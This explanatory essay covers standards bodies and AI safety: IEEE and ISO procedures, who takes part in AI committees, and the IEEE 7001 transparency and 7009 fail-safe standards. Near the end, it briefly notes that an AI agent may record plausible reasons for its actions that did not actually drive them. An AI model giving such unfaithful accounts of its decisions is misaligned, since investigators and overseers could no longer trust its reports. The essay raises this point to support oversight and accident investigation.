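# Standards bodies such as IEEE in AI safety, and whether open, collaborative development aids oversight

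## What is a standards body, and what has been claimed for it in AI safety?

A standards body publishes written specifications that different companies can build to. For example, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, which describes how a device and a router set up a wireless connection. A phone from one manufacturer works with a router from another because both companies followed that standard. The IEEE also publishes standards on artificial intelligence. Since 2016, some engineers and policy researchers have argued that standards bodies could help keep AI development safe, and some of them add that open, collaborative work is easier to oversee.

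ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines a standard as a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by consensus among the interested parties and approved by a recognised body. A standards body is an organisation with formal procedures for writing and approving such documents. A standard may fix the dimensions of a product or describe a test method, and a management-system standard sets out how a company should run its own processes.

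Consensus has a technical meaning in standards work. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in a vocabulary of electrical terms, defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition also requires an effort to take account of every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is not necessary, so one dissenting company has no automatic veto, though the committee must still deal with its objection. At ISO, the chair of the technical committee usually judges whether a draft has reached consensus, after consulting the committee's secretary and the project leader.

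People also use "standard" more loosely. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for "legally binding safety standards", it means law. A standard in the narrow sense is voluntary unless a regulator builds it into a legal rule, and then it is mandatory only where that rule applies.

### Who writes AI standards

IEEE is a professional association with more than 480,000 members. Its Standards Association wrote the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and IEEE (2025) reported having over 100 AI-related standards in its portfolio. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, questions how international IEEE is, because a disproportionate share of its participants come from the United States.

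The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards bodies, one per country. Its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical technology. Since 1987 the two have run a joint committee for information technology, whose standards include the JPEG image format. In 2018 they added a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. Countries send delegations to SC 42, and each country's vote counts equally. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes participating membership in SC 42 among its criteria for assessing a country's work on AI standards.

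The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has run preparatory groups on AI in networks and in health care. Fort reports criticism that its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some major US companies, have dropped out.

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC (which covers electrical technology), have a special role in writing standards that support European Union law, which now includes the AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, not a membership organisation. Its best-known contribution is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which is not binding.

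An industry consortium is a group of companies that agree to write specifications together. Examples in AI are the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and MLCommons, which builds benchmarks. A consortium sets its own membership and procedure, but lacks the wide government recognition that ISO and the ITU have. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that consortium documents often do the same job as formal standards. Interviewees cited this overlap as one reason few companies adopt the formal ones.

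### Why firms adopt some standards and ignore others

Manufacturers adopted Wi-Fi without a law to make them. A laptop that cannot connect to other people's routers is hard to sell, so each company gains more from the standard as more companies follow it. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal separated standards of this sort, which make products or transactions fit together, from standards that deal with externalities, meaning effects that one party's conduct has on others. Pollution is the usual example. (They also count the effects of one country's laws on firms elsewhere.)

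Suppose that following a standard costs a firm *c*, brings the firm a benefit *b*, and spares other people harm worth *h*. The firm will follow the standard unprompted if *b* > *c*, while society gains if *b* + *h* > *c*. With an interoperability standard, *b* is large and grows with every new adopter, so a standard that benefits society is usually worth following for the firm too. With an externality standard, *b* may be small and *h* very large. If *b* < *c* < *b* + *h*, the firm does better by ignoring a standard that would benefit society. Outside pressure adds a penalty *p* for ignoring it, such as a fine or a lost contract, and the firm complies if *b* + *p* > *c*.

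Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, describes the same divide using game theory. Interoperability is a coordination game, in which the players want to match one another. Pollution control resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each firm gains by not complying whatever its rivals do, though all would be better off if all complied. He calls standards for the first kind of problem "network standards" and those for the second "enforced standards".

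AI safety is mostly an externality problem. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Testing the model for that ability takes the developer money and time, and its rivals may not wait. Developers have some commercial reason to be careful, since customers will not pay for a system that leaks their files or gives dangerous advice, but that reason weakens the less the victims have to do with the sale. Roberts and Ziosi find comparatively little demand for standards that let one company's advanced AI work with another's, and much more effort on standards meant to make AI safer or to reconcile the rules of different countries.

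The line between network standards and externality standards is not always clear. Cihon classes ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, as a network standard, a best practice that firms adopt to compete. Roberts and Ziosi class it as an externality standard. Both classifications make sense because a security breach hurts both the company and the people whose data it holds. Interoperability standards also don't always spread by themselves. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that large AI companies tightly control their interfaces, and that open standards for connecting AI systems are unlikely to emerge without government involvement.

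Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a standard for managing the safety of a vehicle's electronics throughout its life, partly because safety regulations and import rules call for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how developers might argue that a system is safe, contrasts this with a lack of relevant standards for frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

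### From IEEE's initiative to Cihon's argument

IEEE launched its Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems in April 2016. The initiative's first product, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), appeared that December as a draft for public comment. More than a hundred people from universities, companies and governments contributed, in eight committees covering subjects from personal data to autonomous weapons and superintelligence. The draft's stated purpose, which was fairly modest, was to advance public discussion of how such technologies could reflect moral values.

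The initiative also had a more practical aim: to feed ideas into formal IEEE standards. By the time the draft came out, IEEE had approved three standards projects, on ethical design, transparency and data privacy. Bryson and Winfield (2017), in *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, add a fourth on algorithmic bias. They explain that once a standard prescribes how to do something, an assessor can check whether a system complies, and compliance gives users grounds for confidence in the system's safety.

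Alan Winfield had earlier welcomed the initiative in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). He observed that most previous ethics efforts had been national, while IEEE had international reach and had already developed Wi-Fi. His point about reach is fair, but Wi-Fi is a weak precedent because manufacturers wanted it for their own reasons.

Two of the 2016 committees recommended oversight in addition to published standards. One called for an independent, internationally coordinated body to oversee whether products meet ethical criteria, both at deployment and as they change afterwards. It cited a proposal for an algorithmic counterpart to the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines. The other recommended that organisations building very capable systems set up review boards of impartial experts.

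Cihon's report of April 2019, written at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, turned the hope into an argument about governance. It begins with competition between countries. A government that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to keep its rules light, others have a reason to follow, and national law alone may therefore fail to hold a common floor. (A commentary in Fortune (2024) later put a similar case more bluntly: governments are too slow to set guardrails for AI and businesses too busy competing.)

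Cihon argues that existing institutions can supply that floor. ISO, IEC and IEEE already have procedures and a record of international work, and non-state groups tend to achieve more when they use structures that states accept. If governments later create a specialised AI agency, it can take over the standards already in place.

These institutions also have experience in bringing experts to agreement. Anyone who wants to change a draft generally has to give a technical reason, and participating researchers help write the text. By comparison, a UN expert group only offers advice, and a legislature hears from a few witnesses. Cihon concedes that politics still plays a part, since sound technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, each of which benefits different parties.

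An agreed standard can then spread worldwide. World Trade Organization rules require member states to use international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate, and multinational companies often find it cheaper to follow one procedure everywhere. Cihon gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, which had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017.

A standards body relies on others to enforce its standards, which are formally voluntary but may become hard to refuse. A government can cite a standard in a regulation or require its contractors to follow it, and a large company can require the same of its suppliers. Compliance may also lower a firm's insurance premium or protect it in a lawsuit.

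A standard's effect on safety depends almost entirely on enforcement. The figures for ISO/IEC 27001 show that a standard can spread internationally, but Cihon classifies it as one that firms adopt largely for their own benefit. His better precedent is ISO 14001, on environmental management, which had over 360,000 certifications in 2017 although certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000. He grants that the larger environmental problems remain despite it. He would most like to see standards for the conduct of fundamental research, but these have no precedent and the trade rules do not cover them. He expects them to need a concerted effort from AI researchers and outside groups.

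He sketches what such standards might contain. Before starting a project, researchers might have to complete a checklist recording what the system should do, how they have made it robust and how they will check it. Later versions might add outside certification and, for high-risk projects, monitoring of large-scale use of computing hardware. He also proposes a common way to measure what AI systems can do, which could be the basis for a future international agreement.

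Two of Cihon's findings fit poorly with the popular form of the claim, which usually gives IEEE the leading role. He considered SC 42 a more promising venue than IEEE. He found government regulations that mandate ISO standards but none that mandate IEEE's, and he judged that IEEE had no comparable experience with enforced standards. He also found the leading AI companies largely absent. In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only ones on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British one.

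Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) have since made a more legal version of the argument. In *Position*, they argue that laws should define acceptable AI and standards should specify how a company demonstrates it. They propose that each system carry a machine-readable label covering bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Their model is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that spread after a US executive order and government purchasing rules required it. That precedent supports Cihon on enforcement, because the pressure came from the US government, a large customer that could insist on the list.

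### Three claims in one

The case for standards bodies in AI safety combines three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that standards bodies can help scientists, engineers and companies agree on safe practice by hosting their discussions. Attendance lists and finished documents help test this claim, as does checking whether anyone whose agreement matters was absent.

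Another claim is that the documents change what developers do. Evidence for this has to come from developers' conduct, such as a company running a test it would otherwise have skipped or holding back a release. Attendance at meetings is not enough, because a company can send delegates to every meeting without changing its own practices. A company that never took part may also follow the standard exactly because a customer requires it.

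The remaining claim is that openness makes oversight easier. People who make it often conflate an open process with open release. In an open process, outsiders can take part in making the rules, see drafts and read the result. ISO describes standards as the product of such a process, in which all stakeholders can have their views considered, although Fort points out that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall. Open release means publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its code or the research methods behind it for anyone to use.

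Developing standards openly and releasing models openly are separate choices, and neither requires the other. A committee could publicly draft a standard that requires developers to keep their weights private, and a company could publish its weights while giving outsiders no access to its safety rules. The IEEE contributors of 2016 already saw that the two raise different questions. They wanted researchers to discuss safety problems freely across companies and borders, but for other results they found the case for openness "not quite so clear-cut", because disclosure carries its own risks. Cihon looked for a middle course in partial openness, where a laboratory that credibly commits to a published standard shows outsiders something about how it works without giving them the system.

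## How does IEEE write a standard, and who takes part?

In a letter to the US Agency for International Development, IEEE-USA (2024) said that IEEE standards come from an open process that engages industry and a broad community of stakeholders. The formal rules fit this description. Anyone with an interest can attend the meetings, and no single interest group may make up more than a third of the voters. However, taking part requires time and money. Studies of other bodies' AI committees have found that large companies do much of the work, while several leading AI developers do not take part.

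### From request to draft

Every IEEE project has a standards committee that supervises it from start to finish and maintains the standard afterwards. The IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires this committee to file a project authorisation request (PAR), which sets the project's scope, within six months of deciding to start. Once the Standards Board approves the PAR, the committee has four years to finish. It can ask for an extension of a year or more, and if it doesn't, IEEE may withdraw the project.

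A working group then writes the draft. Its meetings are open to all interested parties, though it may charge a fee to cover its costs. Everyone present must disclose their employer and any other affiliation, and the minutes record these disclosures. A participant who conceals an affiliation can lose the right to vote. Journalists may attend if they announce themselves, but IEEE does not encourage them to attend.

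A working group should strive for a balance of interests when drafting a standard, but only the final ballot must have one, according to the procedures of IEEE's petroleum and chemical industry committee (IEEE PCIC, 2025). The group can therefore consist largely of developers' employees if few other people take part. The supervising committee must still report any sign that one interest, person or organisation dominates the work.

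### A worked ballot

When the draft is ready, IEEE invites everyone who has registered an interest to join a balloting group. The invitation stays open for at least 15 days. Members pay a fee for voting privileges and classify themselves by their relation to the subject, for example as producers, users or general interest. No category may exceed one third of the group. No one can join once voting starts, and members have at least 30 days to approve the draft, disapprove of it or abstain.

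Suppose the group has 80 members and 64 of them reply, with 45 approvals, 13 disapprovals and 6 abstentions. If all 13 objectors give reasons, the draft passes IEEE's three tests:

- **Return:** at least 75% of the group must reply. Here 64/80 = 80%.
- **Abstentions:** these must stay below 30% of the replies. Here 6/64 = 9.4%.
- **Approval:** at least 75% of those who approve or disapprove must approve. Here 45/(45 + 13) = 77.6%.

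The draft passed narrowly. It would have failed if two approvers had voted against it (43/58 approval, or 74.1%) or if three of the 16 people who never replied had objected (45/61, or 73.8%).

A disapproval counts against the draft only if the voter submits a comment with it, and the comment should specify the change that would win their approval. If three of the 13 objectors had given no reasons, the approval rate would have risen to 45/55, or 81.8%.

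The one-third limit stops any category from passing a draft alone, but a category can still block one. In a group of 80, up to 26 members could be producers, and if everyone voted and all 26 objected, approval would reach only 54/80, or 67.5%. A united industry could therefore delay a safety requirement it disliked. The categories are also somewhat imprecise, because individuals choose their own based on their technical background, and colleagues from one company may choose different ones.

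### What happens to the objections

After the draft passes the first ballot, the working group must still address the 13 objections. The group, or a part of it, must consider every comment, record whether it accepted, revised or rejected the proposed change, and explain any departure from what the commenter asked for. It must also make a reasonable attempt to satisfy the people who voted against the draft.

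Suppose the group rewrites a clause and five objectors switch to approval. The approval rate rises to 50/58, or 86.2%, with eight people still opposed. The group then sends the changed text back to all 80 members for a further vote of at least ten days, called a recirculation. It also sends them the eight remaining objections, word for word, with the objectors' names and the group's replies. Members can change their votes after reading these, so a persuasive objection can still win support. If someone disapproves with a new comment that is within scope, the group has to try again to resolve the objections.

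Once the required rounds are over and approval is at least 75%, IEEE treats the draft as having reached consensus, even though eight people still oppose it. According to the manual, this is because IEEE owes the majority a quick publication. IEEE then sends the draft and the unresolved objections to a review committee called RevCom, and then to the Standards Board, which decides whether to approve the draft as a standard.

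An objector who has exhausted the supervising committee's appeals procedure can appeal to the Standards Board. The board's three-member panel considers only procedural questions, such as whether a working group failed to answer an objection, and cannot rule on whether the objection was right.

People outside the balloting group can comment on a draft but cannot vote on it. A 60-day public review begins when the first ballot opens, and anyone may buy the draft and submit comments, which the working group must answer.

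A published standard has a ten-year life, and IEEE SA expects the responsible committee to revise it within that time. If it isn't revised, it eventually becomes inactive. A committee can instead publish a trial-use standard, which expires after three years, if the technology is very new or the draft has many objections that the group cannot resolve.

### Votes for people, companies and countries

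The example above could describe either of IEEE's two kinds of ballot. In an individual ballot, people vote for themselves, so several employees of one company can each vote. In an entity ballot, each member organisation has one vote. Its representative must declare that no other voter knowingly represents the same organisation's interests, and that the organisation is not paying anyone else to take part in order to sway the result. When the supervising committee files the PAR, it states which kind of ballot it will use.

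ISO and IEC count votes by country. Their AI subcommittee, SC 42, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Before a vote, each country's standards body agrees on a position with a "mirror committee" of companies, researchers and other interested parties.

| | IEEE individual ballot | IEEE entity ballot | ISO/IEC vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| An academic | Pays the fee and has the same vote as a company engineer | Votes only as the representative of a member organisation, such as a university | Joins a national committee and tries to persuade it |
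| A start-up | Can have employees vote, if it can spare them | Has one vote, like a multinational | Usually has one national committee to influence, where a multinational has several |
| A government | Its officials can vote, with no extra weight | An agency can hold one vote | Must persuade its national standards body, which is often a private organisation |

The individual method suits independent academics best, but it also makes it easiest for a large employer to fill a working group with its own staff. The entity method solves that problem but excludes people who don't represent an organisation.

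National committees usually charge for membership, but the fee is not always what keeps people away. *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (White and Larsson, 2025) reports that AI Lund, a network at Lund University, has supported membership of the Swedish AI committee and that any employee of the university can get involved. White and Larsson still think academics take part far too little, and point to the other work people give up to do it.

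### Who has the time

Roberts and Ziosi wanted to learn how such committees work in practice. There is little public data on who drafts or adopts standards, so they relied on semi-structured interviews with their 50 experts. They looked for people with different stakes: members of the established standards bodies, people from rival institutions such as industry consortia, and officials and company staff who use standards. They did this because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. One interviewee said that some of his colleagues saw every problem as one for ISO to solve.

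The interviews focused on fairness standards for large language models, which the two researchers did not choose as representative of all AI standards. The study shows how insiders understand the process but cannot show how common each problem is. ISO funded the research with a grant, which makes the criticisms of ISO's process somewhat more credible.

Some interviewees were positive about participation, and one called AI the most diverse standards work they had ever been involved in. But according to the interviews, civil society organisations, small and medium-sized companies, and participants from poorer countries were under-represented because of the time and money required. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

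The sharpest contrast was between paid and unpaid participants. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people very well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. The 80-hour figure is probably an exaggeration, since it equals two full-time jobs, but other interviewees also described a few established companies as very influential. Some said that these companies place experts on several national committees and so influence more than one country's vote.

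Richer countries sent much larger delegations and spoke more. Poorer countries often abstained because they had participated less in the discussion. ISO and IEC give each country an equal vote, but that vote gives little influence to a delegation that could not follow the work.

Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Interviewees said these companies lacked a tradition of taking part and that externality standards gave them only a weak incentive to do so. The companies put their effort into faster-moving groups instead.

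For the safety of frontier models, the absence of the companies whose models cause the most concern may matter more than the influence of the companies that do attend. A committee can meet every formal requirement for consensus without any commitment from the absent companies.

### Counting the members of the European committee

The most detailed count of participants is for JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up to write AI standards. Some of these are harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to spell out what the AI Act requires. The committee publishes no membership list, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else was present.

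*Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, therefore relied mainly on LinkedIn. It found 143 people who claimed to take part in JTC 21, or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 55% worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, usually one person per company, while Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

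The few national committees that publish their membership look similar:

- In France, industry made up more than half of the AI committee, researchers 18% and civil society 4%.
- In Britain, industry again had more than half of the seats, and two of the 89 members came from civil society.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

The British list included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Cihon found no leading AI organisation on that committee in 2019, so at least the large technology companies have joined since.

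Membership lists probably understate the imbalance among those who do the writing. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Another expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to voice much the same opinion: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, but has influence over how the committee reaches it.

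The sample may cover less than half of JTC 21, since the Commission told the campaigners that the committee had more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300. The sample may also over-represent consultants, who can win clients by advertising their role, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias in who reports membership online.

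The replies to these findings differed. The European Commission (2025) said that inclusiveness was a priority. In the passages Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, it also acknowledged that industry still held the majority, which it considered natural for highly technical work, and said that civil society was better represented than in other areas of product safety. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can.

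A year later the European Commission gave a different account. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply doesn't include a response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

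How consultants are classified could explain the whole disagreement. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample were counted as independents, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%. The better label depends on who pays them, and consultants on JTC 21 do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from the campaigners, who wanted the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes made public. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but asked for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

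IEEE discloses more about who takes part. Once it has approved a standard, IEEE SA supplies on request a list of the balloting group with each member's affiliation and interest category. A researcher could use these lists to count the voters on IEEE's AI standards directly, without searching LinkedIn. The European figures are only indirect evidence about IEEE, because its ballots do not go through national delegations.

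### Whether numbers decided the outcome

A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, shows the influence and limits of corporate participation. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and JTC 21 had to write the standard for it. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject.

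Other members objected. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. They also use "risk" differently, with the standard covering risks to the organisation and the Act covering risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keep what fitted and depart from the rest.

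In October 2026 the EU gave legal recognition to its first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that using the standard is voluntary, but that a provider who applies it is presumed to conform to the Act's quality management requirements.

So the companies with the most experienced delegates did not get the text they wanted, although the argument took more than a year. They faced organised opposition and the Commission, which can refuse to recognise a harmonised standard. SC 42 had no law to satisfy and no official to check the result. According to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a regulation. IEEE's procedure also lacks an outside reviewer like the Commission.

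### Grants, training and public comment

The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work. The European Commission puts the average annual grants at €1.65 million for the small-business organisation, €1.37 million for the consumer one, €833,000 for the environmental one and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The grants cover work on standards of every kind, from machinery to AI. The four can speak in JTC 21 but cannot vote on its drafts.

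These groups have still gained some influence through money and persistence. The small-business organisation chairs the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management and quality management. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, which helps to produce ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a public guide to the work of the AI committees. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. It can help outsiders find the right meeting, but someone still has to pay for the time they spend attending.

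ISO offers courses on drafting and procedure, but the people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed rarely mentioned them as useful. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries. They also suggest that standards bodies credit academic contributions much as journals credit citations. This could help because a researcher who spends two years on a standard may otherwise have little to show a hiring committee.

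Other schemes let people comment without joining. NIST, the US standards agency, has tried "zero drafts", preliminary texts it prepares with wide public input and then passes to a standards committee. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, has also collected outside comments on drafts. Some civil society interviewees doubted that anything short of full membership would give them real influence. Their doubt is reasonable, because the committee decides what to do with a comment and the commenter may not be there to defend it.

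However, some of the experts told Roberts and Ziosi that efforts to include more people had slowed the work. Many newcomers could not attend regularly, so people kept joining midway and reopening questions the committee had almost agreed on. Others misunderstood the procedure and raised points in the wrong way.

IEEE's rules limit this kind of delay. After a draft reaches 75% approval, voters may comment only on passages that have changed, are affected by those changes, or are still under an unresolved objection. The working group can defer other comments to a future revision. If a volunteer finds a serious flaw late, in a clause nobody had questioned, IEEE may therefore publish the standard without fixing it.

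## What do IEEE's AI standards ask a developer to do?

Four of the standards that grew out of IEEE's 2016 initiative describe work for AI developers. IEEE 7001 grades how well people can find out what a system did and why, and IEEE 7009 covers stopping a system safely when something goes wrong. IEEE 7000 brings ethical values into the design process, and IEEE 7003 deals with bias. None of the four limits a model's capabilities. Two unfinished projects, P3395 and P3953, are more relevant to the dangers of frontier models, although P3953 leaves out criminal misuse.

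### Five audiences for transparency

IEEE published IEEE 7001-2021, a 54-page standard on transparency, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft of the standard, which they helped to write. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that person can understand.

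A hospital patient and a crash investigator need different information, so the standard has separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A level requires a particular feature, and the assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably has it. Level 1 was set at what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add. The higher levels are deliberately harder, and some depend on techniques that were still research topics in 2021.

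The standard covers robots and also software, such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems. It includes machine learning and the data sets it uses. It does not explain how developers should build the required features.

They can use the scales in two ways. A System Transparency Assessment grades an existing system, while a System Transparency Specification sets the levels a new design should reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras and motorised limbs. For the specification, they imagine nextVac, a company that makes household robot vacuum cleaners and wants to sell to hospitals.

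| Group | What the levels require | RoboTED (assessed) | nextVac (specified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual, an interactive guide, or answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| General public | The system identifies itself as a machine; higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the developer tested the system; higher levels may add source code and the origin of training data | 2 | 3 |
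| Accident investigators | A recording device; higher levels add detailed logs and the reasons for decisions | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management, then an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails | 2 | 4 |

The developer chooses the levels, ideally after an ethical risk assessment. The assessment of RoboTED, a toy, found that it had no event log, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate, and recommended adding one. The developer should also justify any levels left out of the specification. nextVac stops at level 3 for investigators because its cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. The maker of a general-purpose AI agent could not give the same justification, because such an agent has a wide range of behaviours.

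A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only a user manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare statement of compliance misleading and want developers to report the result for each group.

### Grading an agent that deletes the wrong records

Suppose an online shop gives an AI agent access to its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent deletes 4,000 records that belong to real customers. How much the shop can find out about what happened depends on the level its agent reaches for accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of these levels for robots, so the right-hand column adapts them to software.

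| Level | What a robot needs | What the shop's investigators would have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 4,000 missing records, and no evidence of whether the agent or an employee deleted them |
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident | A replay of the agent's session and the state of the database |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The employee's request, every record the agent read and every delete command |
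| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, plus high-level decisions | The agent's decision to treat people with the same surname and address as one customer |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Why it chose that rule, such as an outdated instruction in a company file |
| 5 | Tools to help investigators visualise the log | A timeline that links each deletion to a decision and a reason |

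At level 2, the shop can tell that the agent deleted the records and can probably restore them. It needs level 3 to see that the matching rule was wrong, and level 4 to find the old file that would cause the same mistake next month. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a similar gap in driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

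The levels for investigators are cumulative. Level 3 requires a standard format, so the agent stays at level 2 if it uses the supplier's private format, even when it logs its decisions and reasons. In 2021 no standard format existed for robots in general, although carmakers had one for vehicle recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) later proposed a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. IEEE 7001 describes the recorder only in very general terms.

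Level 4 is the hardest to apply to a language model. Winfield and colleagues point out that logging a robot's reasons requires access to the inside of its control system, which the robot's programming interface would not normally provide. The shop has the same problem if it rents the model from another company. It can log every command itself, but it depends on the model's developer to learn about the model's internal workings.

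If the agent writes down its own reasons, the language model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on what the agent did. Such a reason would fail the standard's definition of transparency, which requires honest information about causes, but the assessor may be unable to detect the failure. When the drafters debated a version of this problem, some worried that a system's explanation of itself could introduce errors that a plain log would not.

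### Failing safely

A train's air brakes engage automatically when a hose bursts, stopping the train. Engineers call this failing safely. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the LHC particle collider, distinguishes it from fault tolerance. When a component fails, a fault-tolerant system keeps working, while a fail-safe system may shut down the hazardous operation.

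IEEE 7009-2024 applies this idea to systems that act with little or no human control. The project's authorisation request, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), explains that a system can cause harm if it keeps running after a malfunction, so developers and operators need clear technical criteria for ending a compromised operation safely. IEEE (2024) describes the finished standard as a baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. The group also released a list of 505 publications on the subject, though Wallace warns that being listed does not mean a publication influenced the standard. Anyone can download the standard for free.

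The more ambitious 2017 request included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The published standard's scope includes no such scale. A customer can compare two products' transparency levels under IEEE 7001, but probably cannot use IEEE 7009 to compare how safely they fail.

Fail-safe design begins with a list of what could go wrong. In the LHC study's wording, the protection has to work for a "specified class of credible failures". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal can drop out. If the drone lost the signal, it was supposed to retrace its path and land. Its engineers identified hazards, from collisions to an explosion, assessed the risks and derived safety requirements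 from them. They also looked for failures that depend on one another, and tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulated mine. This is the general method of fail-safe engineering, not a list of IEEE 7009's clauses.

Another case involved a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers introduced faults to check that monitoring software would detect them, and it did. But the experiments also showed that some requirements the system had met in simulation were a problem for the real hardware.

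The shop could follow the same steps with its agent. The credible failures might be an ambiguous request, a lost connection and a bad matching rule. A separate program could keep a copy of every deleted record and block the agent after 50 deletions until an employee approves more. The shop would test this by giving the agent a bad rule and checking that the 51st deletion fails. The separate program should enforce the limit because the agent might also misread an instruction to stop at 50. Farrell and colleagues also describe a design for robots that inspect nuclear plants, in which the safety system is physically separate from the control system.

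Stopping is not always safe. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* notes that an immediate stop may be acceptable on some roads but catastrophic on others, so highly automated cars need to keep some functions running until they reach a safer state. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave the shop with two incomplete databases.

### Failures that nobody listed

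All of this works best when engineers know how a system is likely to fail. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a paper on the draft, attributes failures to environmental stresses, the system's inadequate model of its environment, and wear in its components. Engineers have long tested motors for wear, but a language model can fail by giving a fluent but wrong answer, with no error message to trigger a safety mechanism.

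*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that checks an AI component's output against formal rules and switches the system to a safe state if the output breaks them. This suits a car, because engineers can specify how close it may come to an obstacle. It is much harder to write a formal rule that separates a correct legal argument from a wrong one, or harmless code from code that helps an attacker.

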